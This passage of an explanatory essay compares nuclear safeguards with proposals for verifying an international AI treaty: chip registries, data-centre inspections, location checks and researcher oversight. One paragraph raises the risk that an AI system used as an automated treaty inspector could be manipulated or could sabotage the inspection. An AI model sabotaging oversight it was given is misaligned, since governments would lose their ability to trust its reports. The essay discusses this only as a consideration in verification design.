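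South Africa is the best-known success. It joined the treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. The inventory did not mention that the country had once built nuclear weapons, as the Belfer Center notes. South Africa had already dismantled them, and the treaty did not oblige it to disclose them. Inspectors grew suspicious anyway, because the country held so much weapons-grade uranium metal. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk admitted that it had built six bombs, according to *South Africa reveals it had six nuclear weapons until 1990*. (An account by a participant in the inspections, which SIPRI (2023) published, counts seven devices.)

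Inspectors then had to establish whether South Africa had kept anything back. They compared the amount of highly enriched uranium that its pilot plant could have produced with the amount it had declared. In September 1993 the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the two were consistent, though it was still working on the figures for low-enriched uranium. The accounting took two years, even though the government cooperated. South Africa had disarmed before the inspectors arrived, so inspection did not persuade it to disarm.

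Iraq had signed the treaty too. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the material it declared and reported no violation. Meanwhile, Iraq was using undeclared equipment to try to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors uncovered this only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them much wider powers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that the inspectors relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

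Iraq resisted inspections even after its defeat. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment, and Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors for years afterward. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, attributes the obstruction to his fear that inspectors would learn secrets about his security services that foreign powers could use to attack him.

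The Additional Protocol grew out of experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea, according to recollections that PNNL, an American national laboratory, collected from people involved. It improved the chances of finding a secret programme but gave nobody the power to enter a site by force. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its refusal warned other governments that something was wrong.

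### Chips in place of uranium

An AI treaty would need something that inspectors could count, as they count nuclear material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of that material, and that unless one is found, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work. Most proposals would have inspectors count chips instead.

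| In a nuclear programme | In AI | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Chips and data centres | Fairly well, since both are physical and few companies make the chips |
| Enrichment | Training runs | Partly, since both need a lot of equipment but a training run can be much faster |
| Know-how | Research ideas and model weights | Poorly, since weights are a finished product that anyone can copy |

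The comparison with nuclear inspection is strongest at the factory. AI chips depend on TSMC, ASML and the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre and, as a last resort, halt production. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and researchers could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million.

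Satellites can also usually identify large data centres, such as a site with 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, though far from all of them have AI chips. The IAEA carries out over 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year with about 275 inspectors, so an agency of similar size could visit each of these sites at least twice a year.

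Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared computing power is the part of verification most likely to fail as the permitted size of a site falls. Their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster of more than 16 chips, a threshold about 600 times lower.

Like AI chips, uranium has peaceful uses, but inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it. Most reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while bombs typically use about 90%. Inspectors cannot tell by measuring an idle chip whether its owner will use it to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence, so they have to find out what the chip does when it runs.

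Inspectors of an AI agreement would also have to work much faster than nuclear inspectors do, since the largest known data centre could exceed MIRI's training limit in half an hour. A training run leaves less evidence than uranium enrichment, which leaves particles in a building that inspectors can detect years later. Computer records last only as long as somebody keeps them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of everything that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, so that inspectors could examine it afterwards.

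The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest for model weights. If inspectors recover all the missing plutonium, nobody can build a bomb with it, but if they recover one copy of a dangerous model, other copies may still exist.

### What each check would show

The report by Harack and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, is one of three overviews of how governments could check an AI agreement. The others are *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The three are not fully independent, because Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, contributed to the first two and joined Harack and Trager at the expert meeting that informed the third.

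The times in the table come from Scher and Thiergart's estimates.

| Method | What it shows | How ready it is | What secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each AI chip and where it is | Under a year | How much computing power a country has, and where |
| Visits and cameras at data centres | That the declared chips are there and stay there | Under a year for visits, up to two for permanent monitoring | The layout and security of the site |
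| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Two to four years | Only the general area |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | That the chips did what their owner declared | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and weights, if its security fails |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips are ill-suited to a large training run | Needs only minor changes to existing technology | Little about the work itself |
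| A secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing, in as much detail as the parties agree | One to two years to develop, about another to install | Little, if both sides trust the device |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Almost anything that staff know | Under a year | Potentially anything else they know |

Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but 1,000 of them are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the register, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 were missing, they would have to look for about 17,000 to have the same chance.

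The time a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location can also show roughly where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. This check depends on the chip protecting the secret key that identifies it, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys against a determined government.

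Scher and Thiergart describe a check on chip use that is similar to the uranium balance. Inspectors add up the hours for which the chips were available, subtract the hours they can account for, and ask whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden run. At 40% of full speed, one H100 takes about 700,000 hours to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 of them provides 72 million hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for 99% of the hours, and over a year for more than 99.9%. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at a large plutonium plant, where a small percentage error hides a dangerous quantity.

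Harack and colleagues suggest a way to check those hours without handing a rival the model:

1. While the chips work, trusted equipment produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for the data they use. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The owner later supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
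3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Each government learns only the result.

Existing chips have some of the necessary features. Building new ones into chips would take several years, but Harack and colleagues think separate devices, for example in network equipment, might take only several months of focused effort. They concede that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install them at scale.

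If governments needed a system soon, Scher and Thiergart would favour a cruder one in which engineers divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run a chatbot but would be inefficient at training a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The slow connections might also hamper permitted work with images and video, and a change in training methods could weaken the limits.

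The UN board, a group of scientists separate from the UN's AI panel, is more cautious about hardware. It found no consensus that such devices could work between rival governments. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board suggests starting with simpler methods, such as self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify. Before supplying chips for a large training run, cloud companies could also confirm that the developer has notified its government.

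Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology and can cover almost any rule. The Iraqi case suggests they would matter a lot. But a government with military secrets may fear interviews for the same reason Saddam did. Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors question staff on neutral ground and that governments offer whistleblowers asylum.

None of these methods shows that a model is safe. Scher and Thiergart think that within one to four years inspectors could learn to confirm that the model a company tested is the one it uses. But it may be impossible to prove that a test has revealed everything a sufficiently advanced model can do. The methods therefore suit a cap on training better than a treaty that requires inspectors to approve each model.

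### Checking what researchers do

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, and ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, but does not settle which research governments should forbid. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking the use of registered chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

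Much research needs few chips. Scher cites a finding by Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft would not require anyone to register a cluster that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers have to test them at scale. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review training on registered clusters for new methods. This would keep a secret project from using the world's largest data centres, though it would not reveal where a method came from.

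For known AI companies, Scher would rely mainly on automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only apparent violations, so inspectors would never see the rest. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, which is a precedent for using human inspectors too.

Scher notes that an AI reviewer used for automated checks would have to be competent, hard to manipulate and not inclined to sabotage the inspection. A treaty that governments adopted because they could not control a superintelligence would then depend on their control of a weaker AI. That is more reasonable to rely on, but after the incidents of 2026 inspectors would want human checks as well.

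Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects. Scher points to the American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member countries demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. No country has used that power, so nobody knows whether a major country would comply.

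Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. A secret data centre is the hardest case, especially once AI can do the research itself. Until then, a secret project needs rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. Afterwards, it may need only chips and a capable model, leaving few employees to inform on it.

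Scher warns that the measures could also do harm if governments used them for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Software that monitors everything a researcher types carries much more of this risk than a whistleblower scheme, which carries little. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions. That uncertainty seems right, because nobody has tried to verify anything like them.

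### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to still be limited after five years. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of their methods to need years of research, but stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

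Both estimates assume that governments want to succeed. Scher and Thiergart imagine worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harack and colleagues say that without such will, AI computation will remain largely unverifiable. They also note that countries agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades.

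Those years begin only when somebody starts the work. In April 2026, about a year and a half after Scher and Thiergart's survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found the hardware methods "unevenly mature in practice". Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project would need. A government that wanted a treaty within a year or two would have to begin with registries, inspectors and interviews, and accept that these methods reveal more secrets than the hardware eventually might.

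Technical readiness may not be the main obstacle. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose own organisation proposed the conditional treaty, do not analyse legal and commercial barriers or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

Many scholars think AI and nuclear technology differ too much for the analogy to hold. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and also cites several sceptics, including Kaushik, Stewart, and Klyman and Piliero. They object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than one kind of weapon, that it is harder to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Others add that governments don't agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

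Hatz replies that the differences can make a comparison useful. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that froze the American lead could fail for the same reason, even though chips are different from uranium. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI version of the IAEA would work.

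Belfield defends the IAEA as an institution. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They are now extensive, and 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the agency. An AI agency could likewise start small. However, the IAEA got the Additional Protocol only after 35 years of inspections and after it had missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. An AI agency could not learn from failure in the same way if one failure could be final.

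The IAEA's record also comes mostly from inspecting countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the five countries with a veto in the UN Security Council, to accept full safeguards. An AI treaty would have to work on two of them, the United States and China, from the start.

Arms control between the superpowers may be the better precedent. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years watching the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at one in Utah. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", and the Senate approved the treaty anyway. By then both governments had decided that they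 were better off without the missiles. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, doubt that a comparable agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like and what each would gain from restraint.
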